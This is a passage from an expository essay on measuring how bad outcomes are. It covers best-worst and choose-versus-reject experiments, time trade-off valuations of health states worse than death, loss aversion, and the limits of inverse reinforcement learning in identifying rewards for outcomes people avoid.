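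Dyachenko, Reczek and Allenby (2014), in *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, concluded nearly the opposite from a national survey about hair care. They found that best and worst answers come from different processes. People seemed to answer in two steps and were more likely to pick the worst option first. Coefficients were larger for the second answer than for the first, and asking for the worst also made them larger.

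A larger coefficient means that differences between the options have more influence on the answer. If all the customer's scores for the desserts doubled, the weights would go from 6, 3 and 1 to 36, 9 and 1, and under the reciprocal rule the customer would pick jelly as the worst 88% of the time instead of 67%. Doubling is only an illustration, but it shows that a difference in coefficients can easily have a larger effect than the few percentage points at issue in the impossibility theorem.

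These results conflict less than they seem to. If worst answers have larger coefficients, people may still have only one ranking and be more consistent about its bottom than its top. Dyachenko and colleagues interpret their finding similarly, saying respondents are surer about what they like least. The two effects would also have partly cancelled out in their survey, since people who named the worst first gave their best answer later. The studies do disagree about whether people look for the best and the worst at the same time or one after the other.

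This disagreement hardly matters for a system that only has to rank the options, but it matters more for one that has to measure how far apart they are. Larger coefficients for worst answers could mean that bad options are further apart in value than good ones, or that people make fewer mistakes about the bad ones. The choices alone fit both explanations. If a developer pooled best and worst answers as though they were equally reliable, the gaps at one end of the scale would come out too wide or too narrow.

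Dyachenko and colleagues tried both normal noise and the lopsided noise behind Luce's rule on the hair-care survey. They found both plausible and recommended the Luce version for practical reasons, so the survey doesn't settle the question about noise either.

### Choosing versus rejecting

Hawkins and colleagues noted that experiments on accepting and rejecting options had produced rather different results from their own. The best-known are by the psychologist Eldar Shafir, whose *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) reported that people can choose an option more often than its rival when asked to choose, and also reject it more often when asked to reject.

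In one of his problems, 170 people imagined serving on a jury that had to give one of two divorcing parents custody of an only child. Parent A was average in everything, with a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, a lot of work travel and minor health problems. Half of the participants said which parent should get custody, and 64% of them chose Parent B. The other half said which parent should be denied custody, and 55% of them chose Parent B.

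These percentages should add up to 100, because denying custody to one of the two parents gives it to the other, but they added up to 119. A model with a single scale and the same noise for both questions cannot produce that total, however the noise is distributed. This is therefore a much more serious failure of symmetry than the one in the impossibility theorem.

Shafir called options like Parent B "enriched" because they have more good and more bad features than their "impoverished" rivals. He proposed that people look for reasons to choose when choosing and reasons to reject when rejecting, and an enriched option supplies both. His explanation differs from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, because in his account a feature's weight depends on whether people are asked to choose or reject.

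In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people online. The table shows the seven problems with two options. "Chose" is the share of people who picked the enriched option when asked to choose one, and "kept" is the share who rejected the other option when asked to reject one. If people always rejected the option they would not have chosen, the two shares would be equal.

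| Problem | Chose, 1993 | Kept, 1993 | Chose, 2021 | Kept, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 64% | 45% | 54.3% | 52.5% |
| Holiday | 67% | 52% | 44.4% | 48.6% |
| University course | 75% | 65% | 54.5% | 59.4% |
| First lottery | 75% | 50% | 81.7% | 68.8% |
| Second lottery | 77% | 60% | 85.2% | 66.6% |
| Ice cream | 72% | 55% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Political candidate | 21% | 8% | 9.3% | 29.1% |

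In 1993, people favoured the enriched option more when choosing than when rejecting in every problem. In 2021, they clearly did so only for the two lotteries, and they did the reverse for the candidate problem. The average effect across all eight problems fell from 0.32 standard deviations to −0.01. Another large project, Many Labs 2, had already given the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries. It found a small effect in the opposite direction to Shafir's, according to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a record of replications.

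The 2021 results still have a pattern. In six of the seven problems, the share who kept the enriched option is closer to 50% than the share who chose it. The accentuation hypothesis, which the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997, could explain this. It holds that people give the differences between options more weight when choosing than when rejecting, because they feel more need to justify a choice. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (Ganzach, 2025) discusses a simpler possibility, that rejecting is harder and people make more mistakes when they do it.

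Mistakes alone can push the total over 100%. Suppose 85% of people want the second lottery and choose it. If mistakes lower the share who keep it to 67%, then 33% reject it, and 85% plus 33% is 118%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

As a rough calculation, suppose one in four of the people asked to reject an option accidentally picked the one they wanted. The 85.2% for the second lottery would become 67.6%, and the 9.3% for the candidate would become 29.7%. The actual figures were 66.6% and 29.1%. The same assumption comes within three points for every other problem except the university course, where it is off by seven. Assuming that half of the people asked to reject guessed at random would give the same figures. We can't tell from the totals which of these happened, if either did. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that excluding participants for reasons such as failed attention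 checks made no difference to their findings.

After answering, everyone also rated both options from "very bad" to "very good". The average ratings of the enriched options differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation between people asked to choose an option and people asked to reject one. So in this experiment, the question changed people's answers without much changing how good they thought the options were.

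But mistakes can't explain everything. They can pull a majority towards 50%, but they can't turn it into a minority unless most people get the answer wrong. In Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, a majority did become a minority. Shafir and Cheek argued that the old descriptions no longer worked because attitudes had changed. When they asked people to rate the parents' features, they found that the supposedly neutral Parent A now looked quite good. They then wrote two new versions of the custody problem, using features whose ratings they had checked:

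- In the first, 71% of people gave custody to the enriched parent and 57% denied it to the same parent, for a total of 128%.
- In the second, the figures were 67% and 52%, for a total of 119%.

The 57% in the first version is the strongest evidence for Shafir's original idea. If the 280 people who answered had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in fifty. The 52% in the second version is close enough to half that confusion could explain it.

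Ganzach concludes that none of the studies using Shafir's design favour Shafir's explanation over accentuation, but doesn't discuss the new custody problems. Ganzach also treats the enriched options in the 1993 study as the more attractive ones, in which case both explanations would predict the same result. The enriched political candidate was an exception, because only 21% of people chose that candidate and 8% kept them. This fits Shafir's explanation, whereas accentuation predicts that more people would keep an unpopular candidate than choose one. In 2021 the same problem produced the result that accentuation predicts.

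Shafir and Cheek's defence has weaknesses too. The original ratings from 1993 no longer exist, so nobody can check how much attitudes have changed, and their paper updates only one of the eight problems. It seems likely that both explanations are partly right, and that Shafir's effect is real but appears only when the options are carefully balanced.

### How large the asymmetry is

The experiments in which worst choices mirrored best choices differ in two ways from those in which they didn't. Hawkins and colleagues asked people to pick the best and the worst, which is a judgement about ranking, while Shafir asked people to award or deny something, which is a decision they may need to justify. The options also differed. Parent B had many good and bad qualities to weigh against each other, while a rectangle's area has none. Because the wording and the options changed together, the results don't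 show which matters more. Asking people which of Shafir's parents is worse, without mentioning custody, would help separate the two effects.

The effect in the first new custody problem is large for a change in wording. When choosing, people favoured the enriched parent by 71 to 29, and when rejecting, they favoured the other parent by 57 to 43. That is a shift of about 1.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. In the patient's case, painless death and months of agony are 20 points apart, so a shift of that size would be far too small to change which is worse. But nobody in these experiments was choosing between outcomes nearly as bad, so the shift could be larger or smaller for such outcomes. Developers could run a similar check on a reward model by asking it which response to keep and which to discard.

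A shift of this size could still matter a great deal for measuring how bad an outcome is. Suppose a patient is comparing an ordinary day, which is an impoverished option, with a treatment that might bring full recovery or months of agony, which is an enriched one. If the patient's true utility for agony is −20, the patient should accept up to a 6.7% chance of it. But if asking which option to choose makes the treatment seem 0.6 points better, and asking which to reject makes it seem 0.6 points worse, the patient would accept up to an 8.7% chance when choosing and 4.7% when rejecting. An interviewer who took those answers at face value would put the utility of agony at −13 from the first answer and −33 from the second.

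## Measuring outcomes worse than death

Health economists have tried for decades to assign values to states that people consider worse than death. Health services use these values to decide which treatments to pay for, measuring benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in any other state counts as that state's value. A treatment that moves someone from a state worse than death, valued at −0.2, to one valued at 0.5 for a year produces 0.7 QALYs. As with the patient's utilities, the zero is a convention, and *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, argues that no theory of utility requires it to be set at death.

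Much of this work uses EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels of severity for each, which gives 243 possible health states, and the newer one has five, which gives 3,125. Researchers interview members of the public to value some of these states and use a statistical model to estimate values for the rest.

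### The time trade-off

In the usual interview method, the time trade-off, a person chooses between ten years in some state of health and a smaller number of years, x, in full health, with death at the end of both. The interviewer varies x until the person finds the two lives equally good, and the state's value is x/10. Someone who thinks ten years with a bad back are as good as seven healthy years values the bad back at 0.7. The standard gamble is similar but varies risk instead of years of life.

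The standard time trade-off can't measure how much worse than death a state is. A person who would rather die today than spend ten years in the state prefers even zero healthy years to it, and the interviewer can't offer a negative number of years.

*A uniform Time Trade Off method* (Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2009) describes how a British study in the 1990s got round this. When someone called a state worse than death, the interviewer asked them to choose between dying immediately and living for 10 − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. The worse the state, the more healthy years the person needs to make up for it. The state's value is −x/(10 − x), so someone who needs four healthy years to make up for six in the state values it at −4/6, or −0.67.

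Near the bottom of the scale, this formula turns small changes in x into large changes in value. Raising x from 4 to 4.25 lowers the value only from −0.67 to −0.74, but raising it from 9.5 to 9.75 lowers it from −19 to −39. The study let people trade in steps of three months, which made −39 the lowest possible value. With steps of a year it would have been −9, and with steps of a month, −119. Researchers therefore rescaled the negative values to between 0 and −1, often by replacing each value v with v/(1 − v), which turns −0.67 into −0.4 and −39 into −0.975. After rescaling, a tenth of a point below zero no longer means the same as a tenth of a point above it, but health services continued to add positive and negative values together.

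In a newer method, the lead-time trade-off, the person chooses between x healthy years and ten healthy years followed by ten in the state. If the person would accept fewer than ten healthy years to avoid the state, it is worse than death, and its value is (x − 10)/10. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) tested a method that starts with the ordinary question and moves to the lead-time version only for states where people would trade away all ten years. This composite method is now standard for the five-level questionnaire.

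For a person who simply adds up the value of each year, both methods give −0.67. In the lead-time question, this person would accept as few as 3.3 healthy years. Now suppose each year matters 5% less to the person than the year before. In the older question, the bad years come first and the compensation comes later, so the person needs 4.6 healthy years, which gives −0.86. In the lead-time question, the bad years are a decade away, so the person would accept no fewer than 5.4 healthy years to avoid them, which gives −0.46. The person and the state are the same, so the difference comes only from the procedure.

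The methods differ even more for very bad states. This is what each would record for someone who does add up the years exactly:

| True value | Older method | Older method, squeezed | Composite method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.4 | −0.67 |
| −3 | −3 | −0.75 | −1 |
| −9 | −9 | −0.9 | −1 |
| −100 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 |

The composite method can't give values below −1, because nobody can give up more than the ten healthy years on offer. If we divide the fictional patient's utilities by 10 to put them on this scale, months of agony are worth −2, which the method could not record. Devlin and colleagues argue that values below −1 can make sense. If it takes three extra healthy years to make up for one year in a state, that state is worth −3. They suggest that torture can be so bad that someone would have been better off never being born.

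### What people answer

Many people give negative values. Gandhi, Rand and Luo analysed composite interviews from five countries in *Valuation of Health States Considered to Be Worse Than Death*. In Singapore, 32.6% of the values given by the 1,000 participants were negative. The share depends on which states researchers ask about and whom they ask. *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, which used the children's version of the questionnaire, found that 16.5% of values were negative.

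The negative values contain very little information. In Singapore, the average positive value fell from 0.89 for the mildest states to 0.21 for the most severe, as expected, but the average negative value rose slightly, from −0.98 to −0.89. The correlation with severity was −0.614 for positive values and −0.016 for negative ones, and results were similar in the other four countries.

Part of this could be due to who is answering. Few people call a mild state worse than death, and those who do may be unusual people who give extreme answers, whereas almost anyone might give a terrible state a moderately negative value. Ruling this out requires comparing answers from the same person. In *Testing “Pits” Time Trade-Off*, Liao, Yang and colleagues asked 120 people about pairs of states, one plainly worse than the other. With the composite method, only 17% of people gave the worse state in a severe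 pair a lower value. The figure rises to 78% if ties count as consistent, so most people gave both states the same value.

Many of those ties are probably at the floor. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L in Taiwan*, about 13% of values were exactly −1. Some people's true values may have been lower, but the question gave them no more years to trade. *Censoring in the time trade-off valuation* (2023) describes how the Taiwanese interviewers checked this by asking an extra question when people seemed to want to go lower. Devlin and colleagues raise another possibility, that people who trade away all their years only mean that the state is very bad, without having a specific value in mind. In nineteen interviews for *How Do Individuals Value Worse-Than-Dead EQ-5D-5L Health States*, some people carefully weighed years against health, but others took shortcuts such as ignoring parts of the description.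 Participants also had trouble imagining the states and switching from one kind of question to the other.

Liao and colleagues got better answers with a new method that compares each state with the worst one the questionnaire can describe, known as the "pits", instead of with death. With this method, 53% of people gave the worse state of a severe pair a strictly lower value. The new method helps rank bad states, but the researchers still had to use the composite method to find out how far the pits lie below death.

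Even whether people judge a state to be worse than death can depend on the question. Before asking the trade-off questions, Devlin and colleagues had their 109 participants sort cards describing states of health, and one for death. Nearly everyone put death last. Many of them then gave trade-off answers that implied some states were worse than death. They may have changed their minds on reflection, or they may have sorted the cards in the order things happen, with death at the end.

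The context people imagine also affects how many health states come out as worse than death. Kinchin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does context matter?*, had 5,371 people choose between states of health and immediate death, sometimes while imagining a terminal illness. For British participants, 12.2% of all the states came out as worse than death without the imagined illness, compared with 24.6% when they imagined having three months to live and little support. The share also roughly doubled in Australia, from 15.5% to 32.5%, and nearly tripled in Ireland, from 5.3% to 14.7%.

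Official figures are also unstable in this way. The English values published in 2018 in *Valuing health-related quality of life* put 5.1% of health states below zero and the worst state at −0.285. The British values from the 1990s had put about a third below zero and the worst at −0.594. The newest British set, in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues), puts the worst at −0.567. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied the 2018 values and the newest ones to the same 7,169 people. The overall averages were almost identical, at 0.885 and 0.891. Among people who described their own health as very bad, the averages were 0.313 and 0.243, mainly because the two sets treat pain differently. Some of that gap may come from poor interviewing, since a government-commissioned review criticised the data behind the 2018 values, but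 the review's findings are still disputed.

### Loss aversion

The time trade-off assumes that a state has the same value wherever a person starts from. This conflicts with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and which some methods for training language models now draw on. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually their present situation. The value function is steeper for losses than for gains, which produces loss aversion. In the simplest version, a gain of x is worth x and a loss of x is worth −λx, where λ (lambda) is greater than 1. Someone with a λ of 2 would refuse a coin toss that might win $15 or lose $10, and would want a prize of at least $20.

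In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and got an average of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two reviews with lower estimates. One put λ at 1.31, from 17 studies of lotteries, and the other put it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. All three lower estimates fall outside Brown and colleagues' range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The reviews may disagree because they cover different kinds of choices, although Brown and colleagues found that few features of study design made much difference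 to the estimates.

The reviews agree that λ is above 1, and that alone is a problem for a system that learns only from gains. Someone with a λ of 1.31 and someone with a λ of 2.25 could make identical choices among prizes, so the system could not distinguish them without observing choices that involve possible losses.

Data on losses can mislead a learner too. Suppose the fictional patient has a λ of 2 and starts from an ordinary day, worth 8. A day of moderate pain is 3 points worse, but the patient acts as though it were 6 points worse, so a system that ignored the reference point would score it at 2 instead of 5. It would also score months of agony at −48 instead of −20. If the patient were already in moderate pain, an ordinary day would be a gain of 3, and the system would place the same two days only 3 points apart. Knowing λ would let the system correct for this, but only if a figure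 measured from lotteries and shopping also holds for agony, and there is little reason to assume it does.

Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) note in *Time trade-off*, a review of the method, that loss aversion can distort the time trade-off itself. For example, a person might be asked how many healthy years they would accept in place of ten years in a state really worth 0.6. If they treat ten years in that state as the starting point, giving up years of life is a loss. If they also count losses double, they will settle on 7.5 healthy years instead of 6, because the health gain over those years (7.5 × 0.4 = 3) equals twice the value of the years lost (2 × 2.5 × 0.6 = 3). The interviewer would record a value of 0.75, which is too high.

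### Asking about suffering that few people have known

Better questions may fix some of these problems, but hardly anyone who answers them has been in the states they describe. Cheng and colleagues found that only 1.2% of adults in England reported a state of health worth less than zero on the new British values, though their survey covered private households and so missed people in care homes and other institutions. Researchers can test mild dislikes by experiment, but no ethics committee would let them put someone in agony to measure how much that person dislikes it.

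Most participants therefore have to imagine the state, and may get it wrong. In *Health state utilities associated with X-linked retinitis pigmentosa (XLRP)*, 16.3% of participants gave blindness a negative value. People who go blind may well adapt in ways that others don't foresee. In Devlin and colleagues' study, participants who had been seriously ill gave higher trade-off values, which fits this idea. But people with experience of illness also rated the states lower on a simple scale from worst to best. People may never get used to extreme pain, so adaptation to blindness is a poor guide to it.

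Health states are harder to imagine the longer they last. Attema and colleagues describe states that are bearable for a while and then become worse than death, so a person who can picture a week of severe pain may still misjudge ten years of it. People who call a state "worse than death" may also not mean it literally. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss* warns doctors against assuming that someone who describes permanent unconsciousness this way would want to be allowed to die.

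Although few survey participants have experienced terrible states, such states are not rare in the world, and people who have been through them or watched others do so can describe them. *How to define and quantify a bad death in palliative home care?* used the records of 16,586 Canadians receiving palliative care at home. Of these, 17.5% had pain recorded as horrible or excruciating, and for 8.8% medication did not control it. Sick people can also answer trade-off questions themselves. *Cost-effectiveness of recommended nurse staffing levels for short-stay skilled nursing facility patients* uses values from seriously ill hospital patients, who rated their own health at an average of 0.73 on the third day of their stay and 0.79 two months later. Written testimony also covers torture and other suffering that interviewers could not arrange to study.

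This reply is convincing about recognising terrible outcomes, and fairly convincing about ranking them. Someone who had read a thousand accounts of untreated agony would have little doubt that it is worse than a day of moderate pain, and probably worse than death. It would be harder to tell how much worse, because a survivor who writes that they begged to die has ranked the experience below death without giving it a number. Survivors also write from memory, and witnesses can only judge from outside. The most useful numbers would probably come from people who have recovered from such states and are willing to say how many healthy years they would give up to avoid going back.

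## What behaviour reveals about outcomes people avoid

People take precautions, refuse treatments and leave dangerous places, and these choices can reveal which terrible outcomes they want to avoid without an interviewer asking them to imagine ten years of pain. But someone who is good at avoiding an outcome rarely experiences it, so an observer mostly sees them doing something else. What inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can recover from this behaviour depends mainly on the kinds of mistakes people make and the risks they have to face.

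### What a source of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function that maps a person's true reward function to everything an observer with unlimited data would see. Reward functions that give the same output form a group. A learner can find the right group, but has to guess which reward function in it is the true one.

The intended use of the reward function is also a function, whose output might be the best option on a menu. Guessing which reward function in the group is the right one does no harm if they all lead to the same output. If f is the source and g is the use, this means that g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

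Here are two reward functions for the fictional patient, who now has only three outcomes to choose from:

| | A: full recovery | D: painless death | E: months of agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| Second reward function | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A patient who always takes the best option picks A under both reward functions, so the two functions belong to the same group. A system that has to find the best option can use either one, but a system that has to find the worst option gets E from the first and D from the second.

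*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this problem is almost universal. Unless there is only one situation with two possible actions, there are always reward functions that share the same optimal behaviour but rank the other policies differently. A learner can still identify the worst option in some cases. For example, if the menu had three options and the patient chose interchangeably between two of them, the third would have to be the worst.

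Other sources leave less open. The table assumes unlimited data and a system that stays in the environment where the learning took place:

| What the learner sees | What stays open | Enough to find the best policy? | Enough to find the worst? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | Usually not |
| Choices of an agent with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of one action | Yes | Yes |
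| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Potential shaping, and rewards in places nobody can reach | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons without errors | The same, plus the scale and sometimes the relative sizes of gaps | Not always | Not always |
| Preferences between lotteries | Potential shaping, the scale, and rewards in places nobody can reach | Yes | Yes |

An agent with Boltzmann noise picks actions by Luce's rule. The last column follows from results about rankings. If all the reward functions in a group rank the policies in the same order, they agree on the worst policies as well as the best. Comparisons without errors can fail to identify the best and worst policies, because order alone isn't enough when policies involve chance.

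Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each situation any number you like, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1), and Φ is 50 for being in hospital and 0 for everything else. The patient then gains 50 extra points on admission and loses 50 on discharge. The two cancel out over the whole stay, so the patient's behaviour doesn't change. However, someone who scanned the learned rewards for the lowest number might conclude that the worst thing that can happen to the patient is going home. To find what is really worst, they would have to add up the rewards over whole courses of events.

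Economists have long studied the same problem under another name. They often remove this freedom by fixing the reward of one action in every situation in advance. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of a bus maintenance study that fixed the reward for replacing the engine. Kang describes this step as a convention that doesn't rule out any preferences, while Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions can be right, because fixing the reward at the wrong value doesn't harm predictions in the environment the data came from but can make them badly wrong in a new one.

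### Why mistakes help in theory

According to the table, a person who makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does. Someone whose choices have Boltzmann noise takes each available action occasionally, including the worst one. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over another equals the difference between their values, so an observer who knew the odds exactly could calculate that difference.

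But the patient's mistakes would be about as rare as in the earlier choice among all five outcomes, with odds of e^−10 for painless death (D) against A and e^−30 for agony (E) against A. An observer might eventually see the patient choose D by mistake, but nobody could make enough observations to see a mistaken choice of E. The record would therefore fit a score of −20 for E about as well as −200.

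A patient whose choices had ten times as much noise would be easier to learn from. This patient would pick A about 71% of the time, D 26% and E 3.5%, and we could estimate the gaps fairly well from a few thousand choices. But the patient would also choose months of agony over full recovery about once in every 28 choices, and people don't behave like that when so much is at stake.

Real mistakes may also be unrelated to how much a person values each outcome. Suppose the patient ticks the wrong box once in every thousand choices and is equally likely to hit D or E. A learner that treated these mistakes as Boltzmann noise would calculate a gap of ln(0.999 / 0.0005), about 7.6 points, and score both outcomes at 2.4. Agony would then tie with painless death and be only 2.6 points worse than a day of moderate pain. Skalse and colleagues stress that the extra information in noisy choices depends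 heavily on the exact form of the noise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the assumption behind its own positive result for noisy agents as unrealistic for human data.

### Places nobody goes

As shown earlier, an optimal agent's behaviour puts almost no constraint on the rewards in situations it never enters. A similar result holds for noisy agents. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that a noisy agent's behaviour determines the rewards only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in situations the agent has zero probability of entering. This holds even for agents with a continuous range of actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel.

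They also show that these places are the same for every noisy agent, whatever its preferences, because such an agent takes every action some of the time. A noisy agent's behaviour therefore leaves rewards unconstrained only in places that random behaviour would miss. An optimal agent's behaviour also leaves them unconstrained in places the agent could reach but has good reason to avoid. When outcomes are as bad as months of agony, people probably behave much more like the optimal agent.

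The same paper proves that the squared error in the learned reward function shrinks quickly, in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, even if the demonstrations don't cover every situation. However, the error measure gives more weight to the parts of the reward function that have more influence on behaviour. In the patient's choice among A, D and E, an outcome's weight depends on how often the patient picks it, so the weight is about 0.000045 for D and 0.0000000000001 for E. An error of 1,000 points about E therefore counts nearly 500 times less than an error of one point about D. A learner could do very well by this measure and still be very wrong about how bad agony is.

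A common version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also can't determine how bad an outcome is for people who always avoid it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this version, in which the reward function is a weighted sum of features. The learner looks for weights that would lead an agent to accumulate as much of each feature, on average, as the expert did. If one feature is days of agony and the expert's total is zero, any weight low enough to keep the agent's total at zero fits the data.

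Large amounts of data don't remove the problem. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips. The 360-million-parameter model captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But if no traveller in the data took a particular road, the trips alone would not show whether it was closed, tedious or dangerous.

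### Choices that involve a risk

People do reveal something about an outcome they never experience when they pay to avoid it. Suppose an observer already knows that the patient values full recovery at 10 and an ordinary day at 8. The patient turns down an operation with a 10% chance of months of agony, preferring an ordinary day. This means that

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × u(E) < 8

so E is worth less than −10. The patient later accepts an operation with a 5% chance of agony, which means that E is worth more than −30. After two decisions, the observer has narrowed E down to between −30 and −10, although the patient may never have been in agony.

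People all the time make decisions in which the chance of disaster varies, such as whether to buy insurance, wear a seat belt or move away from a war. An observer can learn from these decisions without seeing any disasters. This is the best reason to expect behaviour to reveal how people value the worst outcomes.

The variation is essential. Suppose the observer sees only one operation, with a 90% chance of recovery and a 10% chance of agony, and the alternative is a day of moderate pain, worth 5. Even if the observer can infer from Boltzmann noise in the patient's choices that the operation is worth exactly 7 to the patient, this is only the probability-weighted average of the two results. Rewards of 10 for recovery and −20 for agony give that average, but so do rewards of 4 for recovery and 34 for agony.

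Both reward functions fit everything the observer has seen, but they give different values when the odds change. If another hospital offers the operation with a 20% chance of agony, that operation is really worth 4 and the patient should refuse it. The other reward function would value it at 10, so a system that had learned that function would recommend the more dangerous operation even more strongly than the original one. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if rewards can depend on what an action leads to, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can give any average reward to every action whose odds have changed in any way.

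Seeing the patient's noisy choices about both operations would solve the problem. The two averages, 7 and 4, give two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is 10 for recovery and −20 for agony. Rawat and Rust cite a general theorem that watching an agent in two environments with sufficiently different odds can identify its rewards up to a constant. Asking people to compare outcomes directly avoids the problem, because they can compare an operation that ends in recovery with one that ends in agony.

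The observer must also know what odds the patient believed. If the patient turned down the first operation while mistakenly believing the chance of agony was 20%, the refusal shows only that E is worth less than 0. An observer who used the true figure of 10% would wrongly conclude that E was worth less than −10. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the real odds, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. It is especially doubtful for frightening events. After the attacks of 2001, for example, some Americans drove instead of flying.

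Researchers could also learn about E by changing the options. If full recovery were not available, the patient would have to choose between painless death and months of agony, and a single choice would show which the patient considers worse. Some dying people face something like this choice when they decide whether to continue a treatment, and researchers can learn from their decisions.

### The sign of the reward function

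So far, the observer has known how the patient's preferences lead to choices, either because the patient always chooses the best option or because the patient makes mistakes of a known kind. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who lacks this knowledge. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes, and the observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

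Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, all of these would explain why the patient picks full recovery:

| Planner | A | D | E | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 10 | 0 | −20 | E |
| Picks the lowest reward | −10 | 0 | 20 | A |
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | D and E tie |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | A |
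| Picks A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The second row describes an anti-rational patient, who hates full recovery, would love months of agony and always chooses what they like least. This patient makes the same choices as the one in the first row. Adding Boltzmann noise doesn't help tell the two apart, because reversing both the rewards and the direction of the noisy choices leaves the odds of each choice unchanged. Choices about risky operations don't help either, because minimising the average of the reversed rewards is the same as maximising the average of the originals. An observer could remove many of the other ambiguities by watching people in more environments, but not the ambiguity about the sign of the rewards.

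Simplicity gives almost no reason to choose between the explanations in the first and second rows. When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function, turns a program for the first row into a program for the second, so the difference in length is tiny.

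A preference for simple explanations may even favour the wrong ones. The last three rows need only a record of what the patient does, with no theory of why. A realistic account of a human being would be much longer, because it would have to include the size of every bias. In one cited experiment, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

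One weakness of the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was the shortest. They argue that it wouldn't be the shortest in any reasonable language, although there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Occam's razor still wouldn't help find the correct explanation, because the designer would need to know it before writing the language.

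A second objection is that people work out what others want all the time and often agree about it. The paper answers that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. It calls these "normative assumptions" because they include beliefs about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and it suggests building a few of them into IRL.

Learning the sign of a preference, meaning whether someone wants an outcome or wants to avoid it, takes only weak assumptions. We could assume that people usually pull their hands away from hot stoves because burns are bad for them, or that a patient who asks for pain relief wants it. These are still assumptions, since an anti-rational patient who wanted pain would also ask for relief, but hardly anyone would dispute them. Every practical IRL method makes some assumption of this kind, usually that people are roughly rational. The theorem is therefore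 a much bigger problem for learning people's biases than for learning whether they prefer recovery or agony.

Learning the biases has proved difficult. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it, an approach that Armstrong and Mindermann considered promising. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Shah and colleagues found significant practical problems with this approach.

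An observer who knew everything about the patient's utility scale except its sign would need only the sign to work out how to help the patient, and could then reverse the scale to work out how to hurt them. Two scales can be numerically close and still be opposites. Scores of 0.01, 0 and −0.02 for A, D and E differ from their negatives by at most 0.04, but the two sets rank all plans in opposite orders. For this reason, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a measure of distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

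### Treating unfamiliar outcomes with caution

If behaviour doesn't determine the reward of some outcomes, a system could account for that uncertainty instead of guessing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Inverse reward design* (2017). In their example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross varied terrain to reach a target. The designer has dirt paths and grass in mind, and tests the function on maps that contain only those. The robot then has to cross a new map with lava on the shortest route. The designer never thought about lava, so the reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that took the function literally would drive straight through.

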